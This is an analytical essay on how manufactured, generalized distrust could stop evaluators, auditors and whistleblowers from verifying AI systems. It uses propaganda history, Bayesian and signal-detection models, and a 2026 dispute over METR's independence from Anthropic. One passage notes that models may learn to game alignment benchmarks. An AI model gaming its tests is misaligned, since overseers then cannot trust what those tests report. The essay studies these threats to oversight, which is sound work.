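# Generalized distrust as an attack on society's ability to verify AI systems

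## What is generalized distrust, and what does checking an AI system depend on?

Generalized distrust is a readiness to disbelieve sources of every kind, whatever their record. It differs from doubt about a single source or claim, which is much more ordinary. Writers on propaganda have long argued that constant lying can produce generalized distrust, and some now argue that governments and political movements produce it on purpose. It matters for artificial intelligence because almost nobody can personally check whether an advanced AI system is safe, so society relies on verification, which means checking claims about an AI system or its developer against evidence that the developer does not fully control. Evaluators, people or organizations outside the developer, do much of this work by testing AI models or reviewing the developer's safety claims. Whistleblowers, insiders who disclose suspected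 wrongdoing or danger to a regulator, a journalist or the public, also do some of it. Most evaluators and whistleblowers have no power to compel a developer, so their work has an effect only if somebody else believes it and acts.

Suppose an evaluator reports that a new model gives working instructions for a cyberattack, although its developer had promised that it would refuse. Someone could reply that the evaluator tested the wrong model. If that is untrue, it is a targeted falsehood, which is a specific false claim that a campaign wants people to believe. It may do damage for a while, but the evaluator can publish the model's version number, the developer can open its logs, and a second laboratory can repeat the test to settle the dispute. Someone could instead reply that evaluators, AI companies, journalists and regulators all lie, so nobody's test means anything. Logs or a second test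 can't settle that dispute, because they would come from the same groups accused of lying.

A real reply much like this one appeared in September 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, had just proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and had named METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, as an example. Bass (2026), in a post on X, described METR as part of an "Anthropic Network". Bass claimed that a foundation with most of its portfolio in Anthropic stock is behind the funding of both METR and the Tarbell Center. Bass also accused the Tarbell Center of publishing alarming articles about AI in *The Verge*, *Science* and *TIME*, and described METR as an early form of a future regulator. Bass concluded that neither METR nor the people warning about AI could independently assess Anthropic's models "or AI more broadly".

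Some of Bass's claims can be checked. Who funds METR is a question of fact, and the tie Bass describes runs through a foundation's investments, which is much less direct than being "on Anthropic's payroll", as Bass also puts it. The conclusion is harder to test. It is a case of common-cause distrust, the belief that one influence has corrupted all the sources, so their agreement proves nothing. If METR and a science magazine both describe the same flaw, a reader who accepts Bass's account will treat the two reports as one. But the post stops short of generalized distrust, because by its logic a university laboratory that takes no money from the foundation would still be worth listening to.

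A month later, the essayist Scott Alexander relied on that gap in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), which answers the charge that AI companies warn of danger to raise their share prices. He began with experts who do not work for those companies. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. This is a good answer to someone who distrusts companies, but someone who thinks the academics are part of the plot will take it as evidence that the plot is larger.

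### Where the idea comes from

The best-known statement of the idea comes from Hannah Arendt, the political theorist who wrote *The Origins of Totalitarianism*. In a 1973 interview with the French writer Roger Errera, she said that if everybody always lies to you, the result is that "nobody believes anything any longer", rather than that you believe the lies. She explained that a lying government has to keep changing its lies as its politics change, so people hear many different lies instead of one they could live with. She said that people who no longer believe anything cannot make up their minds, and lose the capacity to act, think and judge.

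A neater but fake version of this remark circulates on social media. Berkowitz (2024), in *On Fake Hannah Arendt Quotations*, traced it to the Errera interview and other passages, which somebody had altered. In the fake, constant lying is "aimed at" making people believe nothing, whereas Arendt described this as a consequence of lying and did not claim that anyone planned it. The blogger Goldbard quotes a fuller wording from *The New Yorker*, in which Arendt says that no one believes anything any more "and rightly so". People who stop believing a government that always lies to them are right, at least about that government.

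The deliberate version of the idea comes more from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model* (Paul and Matthews, 2016) described how Russian propaganda had changed since the country's 2008 incursion into Georgia. The firehose has four features: it is high in volume and runs through many channels, it is rapid and continuous, it has no commitment to truth, and it has no commitment to consistency. The lack of consistency is unusual because advice on persuasion usually warns against contradicting yourself. After the Malaysian airliner MH17 was shot down over Ukraine, for example, propagandists put out many rival explanations and watched which caught on.

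Contradiction makes more sense as a way of getting people to give up on working out what is true than as a way of getting them to believe something. In a talk summarised by RAND (2016), Paul said, "A falling tide sinks all boats." If most of the sources that people meet deserve distrust, they are likely to discount the few trustworthy ones as well. Paul suggested that the Russians' long-term aim was to spread confusion and distrust. He also held that volume persuades, and RAND's original report credited the Russian model with some success, both in persuading people and in causing confusion and disrupting truthful reporting.

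In *Misinformation as strategy*, Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026) argue that misinformation has moved from persuasion to "epistemic disruption", in which people with something to gain use it to wear down shared standards of truth and spread uncertainty and distrust. It is less clear how far this shift has gone. In the preprint of their review, *Misinformation*, they wrote that the function of misinformation "has shifted" away from persuasion. In the published abstract, they wrote only that its strategic use to create uncertainty "has grown in prominence", so much of it may still be meant to persuade.

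Szegőfi, Altay and Heintz (2026), in *‘Flooding’ using disinformation*, noted that most accounts of flooding come from case studies and military writing, and that there was no clear evidence on whether it works. One reason for their caution was that the professionals who run such operations gain by exaggerating their results. Flooding in their sense is also narrower than generalized distrust, because it fills one topic with conflicting claims until people stop trying to sort them out. Someone who has given up on knowing who shot down an airliner may still trust doctors, weather forecasters and the local newspaper. To damage the verification of AI in general, distrust would have to spread from one topic to others, and from bad sources to good ones.

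### The chain of verification

Verification of an AI system has six links.

1. A developer makes a claim about its system or its own conduct.
2. Somebody outside the developer gets access to evidence that bears on the claim.
3. An examiner with the skill to read that evidence studies it.
4. The examiner publishes a finding.
5. An audience believes the finding.
6. Somebody acts on it. The developer fixes a flaw, say, or a regulator orders a delay.

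METR's work on Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 covered the first four links, but the last two, belief and action, were outside its control. In a public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI was making its research less than twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that a private version of the report was more hedged. Its central estimate was a speed-up of slightly under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the real speed-up was more than double. METR received the private version and a good deal of other internal data, and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. It published its conclusions in November in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's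 mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Testing, audits and whistleblowing each strengthen a different part of this chain. Testing shows what a model does under set conditions, and another laboratory can often repeat it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by government institutes in Britain and the United States that found safety problems before a model's release, which the developers then dealt with. In an audit, an outside party with access to non-public information carries out a structured examination and states a conclusion. Audits can cover things that testing a model cannot, such as a company's defences against theft or how it decides that a system is safe enough. The same paper grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on the company's word.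 Whistleblowing supplies evidence that the developer never chose to hand over, so it can work where the second link has broken.

Whichever of these produced a finding, an outsider who reads it is mostly relying on someone else's word. Brundage and colleagues say this is because much of the evidence is confidential, and because interpreting it takes expertise even when it is public. Some of the confidentiality is justified, since the details of a safeguard help people who want to break it. The company that can see the evidence also has an interest in the answer, and outsiders without that interest usually cannot see enough of it.

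METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how little of the evidence the public may get to see. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it described the missing evidence as well as it could. A reader of the assessment knows METR's conclusions and roughly what sort of evidence supports them, but cannot retrace the reasoning. Even seeing the redacted evidence would not have settled everything, because much of it had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained quite uncertain about it.

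Better access for evaluators will not solve this problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only a finished model is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still using the model internally, and because much depends on the controls around a model as well as on the model itself. Apollo, another evaluator, wants the same access as an employee. That would let an evaluator learn far more, but the public could check very little of what the evaluator learned.

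Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies seldom make structured, standard claims about safety that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. They report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game those tests. For now, findings about the gravest risks are therefore largely expert judgments. A reader who already thinks that experts lie can dismiss a judgment more easily than a test that anyone can rerun.

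### Distrust, scepticism and deserved distrust

People often use "distrust" for three separate things. The first is simply an attitude. In psychology, *The role of epistemic trust and epistemic disruption in vaccine hesitancy* describes "epistemic mistrust" as a tendency to reject or avoid any communication, and contrasts it with credulity, the tendency to accept too much. (The paper uses "epistemic disruption" for a person's damaged capacity to trust, which is unrelated to the propaganda strategy of the same name.) Because this attitude is a tendency of the listener, it isn't evidence about whether the speaker is honest.

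Healthy scepticism rests on reasons specific to whoever is being doubted. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published two days after Bass's post, Gyges (2026) answered with a flat no. Gyges starts from METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges adds that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. This criticism is at least as hard on METR as anything Bass wrote. But METR could move offices and hire more people, a law could give evaluators powers that no company can revoke, and each change would weaken Gyges's case.

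Psychologists distinguish discernment, the ability to tell true reports from false ones, from response bias, a general leaning towards accepting or rejecting reports. Healthy sceptics try to improve their discernment, while generalized distrust is a strong response bias towards rejecting reports.

Harsh language doesn't reliably show which of the two is at work. Uljan Sharka, the head of a European AI company, told Axios that there was "a big lie" in the safety debate, and VandeHei (2026), in *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*, reported this as an accusation against OpenAI and Anthropic. The accusation comes from a competitor and may be wrong, but it doesn't discredit any other source. From the opposite political direction, Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, dismissed warnings by Anthropic's researchers as hype and scolded journalists for repeating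 them. Jones complained that there was no evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI. Four weeks later, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Evidence can answer a complaint like Jones's, although in this case Anthropic had blacked out most of the strongest evidence.

Other distrust resists evidence. *Public discourse and wilful incommensurability* quotes the view that denialist campaigns seek distrust more than doubt, because "Mere doubt can be overcome with evidence, but distrust cannot". This is a plausible account of what a campaigner would want, but the claim about distrust is too absolute, since people sometimes come to trust a source again after watching it for long enough.

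The last of the three is distrust that a source has earned. A source is trustworthy if it deserves to be believed, whether or not people believe it. *Fostering trustworthy information* holds that information earns trust by following from sound methods, not by being popular. By that standard, some distrust of AI developers is clearly justified. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported two research fellows, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, as saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Both have written papers with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are unlikely to be uninformed outsiders. Some distrust of evaluators is justified too, since Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found many open questions about the field's science and its independence.

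The same person can hold both deserved and manufactured distrust, which makes the two hard to tell apart in practice. *Beyond deficit and coexistence* describes a shift from scepticism about specific content to mistrust of whole institutions, which strategic actors encourage. Experience of injustice can make such mistrust understandable, but it does not make claims based on it true. A campaign against evaluators would work best if it started from a true complaint, such as METR's shared offices, and extended it to all evaluators. It is useful to ask whether any given distrust would shrink if the source behaved better.

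### The hypothesis

The claim that generalized distrust could disable the checking of AI is true only if campaigns can raise generalized distrust, that distrust reaches the people who act on findings, and action then fails. Each of these three conditions needs separate evidence.

Institutions can lose trust through their own conduct without any campaign, so a fall in trust does not show that anybody engineered it. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to shape opinion that hides who is behind it or how it works, whereas Bass and Gyges published their criticism openly. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported attacks on some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put much effort into AI risk. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected over 10,000 posts from that dispute and sorted them into nine lines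 of attack, one of them against METR. Each rose sharply after a former Anthropic employee's public resignation on September 8. Johnston argues that accounts with ties to the AI industry and the White House did much to promote these attacks. Johnston opposes the critics, though, and concedes that some of the loudest had no known industry ties and that well-funded safety groups deserve scepticism too. The post counts measure how often people made each attack, and cannot show that any reader came to distrust METR, let alone to distrust everyone.

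The effect of distrust also depends on who has to believe a finding. When the British and American institutes found problems before a release, they had to convince the developer's engineers, who could look at the failure themselves, so public opinion hardly mattered. Legislators deciding whether to give evaluators legal powers are far more exposed to public opinion, and they have no more access to the redacted evidence than the public does. The same level of distrust among voters might therefore lead legislators to reject a finding without affecting whether engineers accept one.

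The third part can go wrong even when everybody believes a finding, because the finding may still lead to nothing. Gyges expects this of any evaluator that works only as long as Anthropic allows it. If a contract or a law requires action, though, a finding may lead to action even when the public disbelieves it.

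## How could doubting everyone make good evidence useless?

A warning about an AI system can lose force without anyone refuting it if listeners doubt its source. Probability theory can measure how much force it loses. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares several Bayesian models of testimony, in which a listener holds beliefs as probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule after each report. In the simplest model, which the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published in 2003, the listener doesn't know whether a source is perfectly reliable or a randomizer, whose reports have no connection with the truth.

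### What one report is worth

Real evaluators make mistakes, so it is more realistic to let sound sources err. Suppose a sound source reports a dangerous flaw 90% of the time when the flaw exists and 10% of the time when it doesn't. An unsound source reports a flaw half the time either way. Let r be the probability, in the listener's mind, that the source is sound. The listener then expects a report of a flaw with probability

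- 0.9r + 0.5(1 − r) if the flaw exists, and
- 0.1r + 0.5(1 − r) if it does not.

The first number divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the report is if the flaw is real than if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the listener's earlier odds by this ratio.

Suppose a legislator starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of a flaw, which is odds of 1 to 9. If r is 0.9, the ratio is 0.86/0.14, or about 6.1, and one report raises the legislator's belief to about 41%. If the evaluator does the same work but r is 0.5, the ratio is 2.3 and belief rises to only 21%. If r is 0.1, the ratio is about 1.2 and belief rises to only 11.5%.

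The report also changes r. Merdes and colleagues stress that a rational listener revises both the belief and their trust in the source, and they cite experiments in which ordinary people do something similar in simple scenarios. A legislator who thinks a flaw unlikely expects a sound source to report one only 18% of the time, against 50% for an unsound source. After the report, a legislator who began at r = 0.5 therefore thinks the source only 26% likely to be sound. An evaluator can lose trust by giving a true warning that nobody expected. The legislator's estimate rises to 64% only if they later accept proof that the flaw was real.

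Evidence becomes useless only if people think reports are unrelated to the truth, as they are when an unsound source reports at random. Another model that Merdes and colleagues examine, by the philosopher Erik Olsson, allows for sources that are wrong more often than right. If a listener thinks a source is right only 30% of the time, its warning lowers the listener's belief in the flaw from 10% to about 4.5%. The warning is still informative because the listener can treat it as evidence for the opposite.

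### Why agreement can stop counting

People who doubt one source usually consult others. If the legislator thinks each of five evaluators has an even chance of being sound, independently of the others, then each agreeing report multiplies the odds of the flaw by 2.3. Five such reports raise the legislator's belief in the flaw from 10% to about 88%. Enough sources can therefore make up for moderate, separate doubts about each one.

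Common-cause distrust removes this protection. Suppose the legislator still gives the evaluators an even chance of being sound, but thinks they are either all sound or all corrupt, and that corrupt evaluators would all repeat whatever somebody had told them to say. If the flaw exists, the probability of five agreeing reports is now 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.55. If it doesn't exist, the probability is about 0.25, nearly all of it from the chance that the evaluators are corrupt. The ratio is 2.2, which leaves the legislator about 20% confident that the flaw exists, slightly less than after a single report.

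The table shows the legislator's belief that the flaw exists after different numbers of agreeing reports, with a starting belief of 10% and r = 0.5 throughout. In the middle column, the evaluators are either all sound or all unsound, and if they are unsound, each flips its own coin.

| Agreeing reports | Separate doubts | Shared fate, separate voices | Shared fate, one voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% | 21% |
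| 2 | 38% | 31% | 22% |
| 3 | 59% | 43% | 21% |
| 5 | 88% | 69% | 20% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 98% | 16% |

Agreement becomes worthless as evidence when people suspect that somebody has told all the sources what to say. The middle column shows that shared unreliability alone is not enough. Schubert and Olsson (2013), in *Coherence and Reliability in Judicial Reasoning*, proved a related result about witnesses in court. Even if the witnesses are either all reliable or all unreliable, closer agreement by one standard measure makes it more likely that they are reliable, because unreliable witnesses who have not conferred would rarely tell the same story. They also cite the philosopher C. I. Lewis's older point that agreement supports a claim only if the witnesses are independent and each is at least somewhat credible.

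In the last column, belief falls as reports accumulate. Sound evaluators miss a real flaw 10% of the time, so ten of them would usually include at least one dissenter, whereas a corrupt group would always agree. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows the same effect in archaeological evidence, legal evidence and tests used in cryptography, where even a low chance of systemic failure makes high confidence very hard to reach. After five reports, a 1% suspicion of each source separately leaves belief at 99.98%, but a 1% suspicion that they all share one script leaves it at 93%. A campaign could therefore weaken strong evidence without convincing people that a conspiracy is likely.

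Normally, agreement on something odd is especially persuasive. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, discuss how an implausible report from several independent witnesses can earn more confidence than a plausible one, because independent witnesses are unlikely to invent the same strange thing. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) adds that two testimonies that would each persuade nobody can be persuasive together if they agree on incidental details. Two laboratories' reports of the same odd failure in a model would support each other in this way. But witnesses who share a script can agree on odd details too, so a listener who suspects a script can ignore those details.

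Under the one-voice model, if four evaluators report the flaw and the fifth denies it, the legislator concludes that they are all sound, because a group reading from one script would not disagree. The legislator's belief in the flaw then jumps to almost 99%. Few people who suspect a plot would react like that, and they would be more likely to say that somebody staged the disagreement.

Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, stayed at his post on a Philippine island for about thirty years after 1944. His training had taught him to expect faked messages, and that expectation could explain away anything he was shown. *Misinformation, Content Moderation, and Epistemology* (Harris, 2024) recounts how he dismissed as fakes both newspapers from post-war Japan and signed photographs of his own family. When his brother came to the island and sang into a microphone, Onoda took him for an impersonator,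 and felt sure of it when his brother's voice cracked with emotion.

Common-cause distrust can even make criticism backfire. In *The Political Economy of Alternative Realities*, Szeidl and Szucs (2024) model a politician who tells voters that a hostile elite is conspiring to call the politician incompetent. In the real world of the model, the elite reports honestly, so a competent politician expects praise and only an incompetent one tells this story. In the imagined world, the elite always criticises, so even a competent politician has to tell the story in self-defence. Since criticism is certain in the imagined world but only occasional in the real one, a voter who half-believes the story and then hears criticism finds the imagined world more likely. The politician may be competent in that world, so the criticism improves the voter's opinion of the politician.

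Szeidl and Szucs point to the rise in Donald Trump's support among Republican voters at the time of his four criminal indictments in 2023. They also present evidence that scandals raised donations to Republican House candidates from Trump-supporting Republicans. Both patterns fit their model, but its central assumption is that propaganda initially raises some voters' belief in the story, and it does not explain why.

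The model does give a reason for distrust to spread between topics. Critics acting alone won't risk a lie that isn't worth it to them personally, but conspirators can. A conspiracy can therefore explain away stronger evidence, which gives a politician facing such evidence a reason to allege one. Voters who believe the allegation then suspect the same people on other subjects, including ones where no individual would have had a motive to lie. A company that expected a bad audit would have a similar reason to accuse auditors in general rather than one auditor.

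Common-cause distrust is not irrational in itself. The legislator at 20% calculated correctly, and the disagreement is over whether it was reasonable to assume an even chance of a shared script. The philosopher Dentith argues that some conspiracy theories have features that justify limited suspicion, but warns against generalising from it. Evaluators may share a funder or a flawed test, in which case their agreement should count for less. A listener goes wrong by assuming that each new source is part of the plot merely because it agrees with the others.

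Appointing someone to check the evaluators does not solve the problem by itself. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* describes a circular problem for people who design AI to filter misinformation. To know that an item is misinformation, they need to know that the process that flagged it is reliable, but to know that the process is reliable, they need to know that the items it flags really are misinformation. Someone who checks the evaluators is one more source that a suspicious listener can distrust along with the rest.

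### Raising the bar for every report

People can also reject good evidence without any theory about who is corrupt, simply by demanding more of every report. Signal-detection theory describes this case. In this model, each report strikes a listener as more or less convincing. True reports are more convincing on average than false ones, but the two kinds form overlapping bell curves of the same width. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which measures discernment. The listener accepts any report above some cut-off. Response bias, c, is how far this cut-off lies above the midpoint between the two averages, so a positive c means the listener leans towards rejecting reports.

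The listener accepts a share Φ(d′/2 − c) of true reports and Φ(−d′/2 − c) of false ones, where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below the point x standard deviations above its average. If d′ is 2 and c is 0, the listener accepts 84% of true reports and 16% of false ones. If c rises to 1 and d′ stays at 2, the listener is just as discerning but accepts only 50% of true reports and 2% of false ones.

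Such a listener may feel well informed, and a larger share of what they accept is in fact true. If true and false reports are equally common, that share has risen from 84% to 96%. The harm comes from the true warnings they rejected, which are much harder to notice.

A high bar is sometimes correct. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad and only one report in ten is true, the best value of c is the natural logarithm of 9 divided by d′, which is about 1.1. Somebody surrounded by false alarms should therefore be about as sceptical as the listener who rejects half of all true reports. If missing a real danger is nine times as bad as believing in a false one, however, the best value falls to 0. For AI warnings, the prevalence of false reports justifies a higher bar, while the harm of missing a real danger justifies a lower one. A campaign that floods people with false reports therefore pushes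 even sensible listeners towards a higher bar.

Researchers have to measure the two quantities separately, as Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) did when they re-analysed 33 experiments in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*. A cruder measure of discernment, the gap between how readily people accept true and false news, can mislead. In the example above, this gap shrinks from 68 percentage points to 48 even though d′ stays the same. Pfänder and Altay used a gap of this kind in *Spotting false news and doubting true news* because most of their data were averages, but they confirmed their main findings with d′ and c where they had individual answers.

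A person with a high c can still tell better reports from worse ones, so lowering c recovers the lost warnings. Common-cause distrust is harder to reverse because it gives the person a reason to discount the agreement that would normally restore confidence.

### Which side disbelief favours

People who disbelieve evidence keep roughly the beliefs they started with, so the practical effect of disbelief depends on what happens when nobody has proved anything. Suppose first that a developer may release a system unless it is shown to be dangerous, and that the legislator considers this shown when the probability of danger is above 50%. If the legislator doubts each evaluator separately, five warnings raise the probability to 88% and stop the release. Under common-cause distrust, the probability after the same five warnings is only 20%, so the release goes ahead.

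Now suppose the developer must first show that the system is safe, meaning that the probability of a flaw must fall below 5%. A single all-clear from an evaluator with r = 0.9 cuts the probability from 10% to 1.8%, so the system can be released. With r = 0.1, the probability falls only to 8.6%, and the system can't be released. The distrust that allows the release of a dangerous system under the first rule therefore blocks a safe one under the second. A developer in a hurry benefits from general doubt only under the first rule. Under the second, doubt benefits anyone who wants a delay, such as a competitor.

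Accusing an evaluator of bias toward one finding weakens that finding more than the opposite one. Suppose the legislator gives an evaluator an even chance of being sound, but thinks that if it is unsound it is an alarmist, which reports flaws 90% of the time whatever the facts. A warning then raises the legislator's estimate of the probability of a flaw to only 17%, instead of 21%, but an all-clear lowers it to 2.2%, instead of 4.5%. If the legislator instead suspects the evaluator of favoring the developer, and expects it to report flaws only 10% of the time if it is unsound, a warning raises the estimate to 36% and an all-clear lowers it only to 5.8%. To discredit both warnings and all-clears, a campaign would have to spread the idea that evaluators' findings are noise, or make one accusation to some audiences and the other accusation to others.

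Someone can also make good evidence useless by raising the standard of proof, without attacking trust. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* uses the phrase "killer vaccine" as an example. The European Medicines Agency's figures for COVID-19 vaccines show about one reported death per 100,000 doses, and the vaccines did not necessarily cause those deaths. The phrase is misleading because it relies on a standard of safety that people apply to hardly anything else. When a rule requires proof that an AI system is safe before release, demanding near-certainty blocks the release even if everyone trusts the evaluators. The same demand lets almost any system through when the rule instead requires proof of danger to stop a release.

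### Why someone would supply noise

Economists have studied senders who want an audience to believe a particular thing. Deori and Kulkarni (2024), in *Informativeness and Trust in Bayesian Persuasion*, calculate the least amount of true information that such a sender must reveal to persuade a receiver who understands the sender's motives. This minimum need not apply to a sender who only wants people to stay undecided, because that sender isn't trying to convince them of a particular claim.

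*Creating confusion* (Edmond and Lu, 2021) models a sender of this second type, a politician who manipulates information to keep citizens from making informed decisions. The citizens are rational and know exactly what the politician is doing. They correct for the manipulation, so their beliefs are right on average, but those beliefs still become noisier. In the model, social media makes the citizens' underlying information more precise but also makes manipulation easier. Once manipulation is easy enough, the politician is better off and the citizens are worse off. If this carries over to AI, a public that understands the manipulation could have roughly the right level of worry about AI systems in general and still not know which ones to worry about.

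Making fact-checking easier may not solve this. In *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025) model a sender who addresses a large audience and cannot lie about checkable facts. As checking gets easier, the sender publishes vaguer information, and may later turn to falsification and finally repression. They explain that bold claims prompt more checking. This fits poorly with their own rule for when people check, since the value of checking in the model is highest when the public is undecided and falls towards zero as it becomes sure. They also note that earlier work with a single receiver found that a sender may reveal more in order to discourage checking. Their result is therefore little more than a reason not to assume that easier checking always helps.

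Noise can also stop people from acting together. *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (Li, Song and Zhao, 2022) models citizens who can overturn a regime only if enough of them act at once. The regime's best defence is to let some people see its true strength while others see a slightly higher figure. Small differences are enough, and they work better than telling everyone the same thing. Acting on an AI finding can also require coordination, such as when many legislators must vote for the same restriction. Each might find the evidence fairly good but be unsure what the others have concluded from it.

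All these models treat information as a signal that someone blurs. Moldoveanu and Baum (2026), in *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models*, start instead from the fact that public claims rest on chains of testimony, inference, institutional certification, and unspoken trust. They argue that explanations based on echo chambers and the spread of misinformation leave out how people exploit the commitments that normally make such claims trustworthy. A speaker may fabricate something, leave something out, or keep a claim strategically vague. To remedy this, they propose mechanisms for auditing the chain of inferences and repairing breaches of trust.

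This describes AI verification fairly well, because each step, from getting access to publishing a finding, depends on the one before. It also applies to everyone involved. A critic can attack a certificate without disputing the test behind it, and a developer can word a safety claim so loosely that no test could contradict it. A developer who does this breaches trust, and people who notice have good reason to be more suspicious next time. Moldoveanu and Baum offer a vocabulary and a set of mechanisms that are useful for locating an attack, but they don't estimate how much trust an attack would destroy.

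### Whom distrustful people still trust

In the simple models, a listener has the same level of trust in every source, but real people rarely do. Pfänder and Altay found that people were much more sceptical of news that went against their politics. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) cites a 2020 Pew Research Center survey in which 75% of conservative Republicans said they trusted Fox News, while 77% of liberal Democrats said they distrusted it. Later Pew figures, reproduced by Ad Fontes Media (2025), show 49% of Democrats and 16% of Republicans trusting *The New York Times*. But distrusting one outlet doesn't always mean trusting its rival. Only 10% of Republicans said they trusted the right-wing site Breitbart, fewer than trusted the *Times*.

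Gentzkow and colleagues explain how a very small bias can lead to selective trust. People in their model can't observe the truth, so they judge a source by how well it matches their own reasoning, which they wrongly assume to be unbiased. When that reasoning is poor, even a perfect source matches it only weakly, so a slight bias is enough to make a worse source that shares it look better. Suppose somebody's judgments have a correlation of 0.1 with the truth and 0.1 with their party's line. A perfectly accurate source will have a correlation of 0.1 with those judgments, but a source that mixes truth and party line equally will have a correlation of 0.14, and so will seem more reliable. Hearing from a wider range of sources may not help, and can make the problem worse. The problem should be especially bad for AI safety, because so few people can judge it for themselves.

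People can also use general doubt to recruit others to a new authority. The Cardiff University blog post *Red Pills and Rallying Lies* (2022) describes *Out of Shadows*, a 2020 film that promotes the QAnon conspiracy theory. The film opens by pointing out that most of what we take as fact comes from stories and news, and asks whether we would notice if "they" were deceiving us. The post notes that this opening could have come from an introduction to the philosophy of knowledge. The film then makes increasingly outlandish claims, which it presumably wants viewers to accept.

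Onoda still trusted his former commanding officer, and he gave up when the Japanese government sent that officer to relieve him of duty. In the Bayesian model, one trusted source can also change the legislator's belief substantially. After five warnings from evaluators whom the legislator suspects of sharing a script, the legislator's belief in the flaw is about 20%. A sixth warning, from a source the legislator considers separate from the group and 90% likely to be sound, raises it to about 60%. If that source instead says there is no flaw, belief drops to about 4%.

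Selective distrust could therefore harm verification nearly as much as general distrust. A listener who distrusts the few organisations able to examine an advanced AI system may turn to someone who has never examined it. In the model, that person's word carries weight if the legislator trusts them, even if they have seen no evidence.

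## Do influence operations spread general distrust, and does it work?

Simple models of testimony show how much damage general doubt could do if someone spread it. It is hard to establish whether anyone is trying to, because people who run influence operations hide their identities and aims. Scharfbillig, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2026) write in *Fractured Reality*, a report from the European Commission's research service, that information manipulation today often aims "to distract and generate distrust" instead of making people believe a false claim. But a post that calls every politician a liar could be meant to make people give up on politics or to make them vote for an outsider. Operators' internal documents are better evidence of their aims than individual posts. Contradictory messages from one operator and attacks on fact-checkers can also help reveal those aims.

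### Evidence that doubt is the aim

The plainest statement of intent to spread distrust comes from the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that ran fake American accounts on social media before the 2016 presidential election. The 2018 US indictment of the company quotes its goal of spreading "distrust towards the candidates and the political system in general". This goal is broad but limited to politics, so it falls short of generalized distrust.

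Leaked documents from another Russian contractor describe nearly the opposite plan. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) reports on 73 files, dated May 2023 to April 2026, from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under American, British and European sanctions for supporting Kremlin disinformation. The files include plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks meant to shape how people understand politics and what AI chatbots say about it. All of these projects depend on somebody's trust, and a fake encyclopedia is useful only if readers still trust encyclopedias, though an operator might want to discredit existing sources before offering a replacement.

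The purpose of contradictory messages is harder to infer. Broniatowski and colleagues (2018), in *Weaponized Health Communication*, found that Russian troll accounts used one Twitter hashtag to post roughly as many messages in favour of vaccination as against it. The operators can't have wanted people to believe both, so they may have wanted a settled question to look open. Or they may have wanted followers, since arguments attract them and an account with followers is useful for other purposes later.

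Operation Overload comes closest to an attack on verification itself. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* (2024) described how pro-Russian operators sent emails and social media messages to more than 800 organisations, many of them news outlets, asking them to check dubious claims. Most of the claims undermined Ukraine, France or Germany. The operators had fabricated the graffiti, videos and screenshots used as evidence, and they spread these fakes through Telegram, X and their own websites to make them look widespread. CheckFirst, which investigates online manipulation, worked with more than 20 fact-checking groups that shared the messages they had received. It concluded that the operators wanted to divert journalists' resources, and perhaps also to get fact-checkers to amplify the claims by debunking them.

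Neither purpose requires anybody to lose trust in fact-checkers. A fact-checker who spends a day on a fake photograph of graffiti has a day less for everything else. In the chain of verification, this attack uses up the examiner's time, whereas generalized distrust makes the audience less likely to believe the findings. An AI evaluator could lose time this way even if the public trusted it completely.

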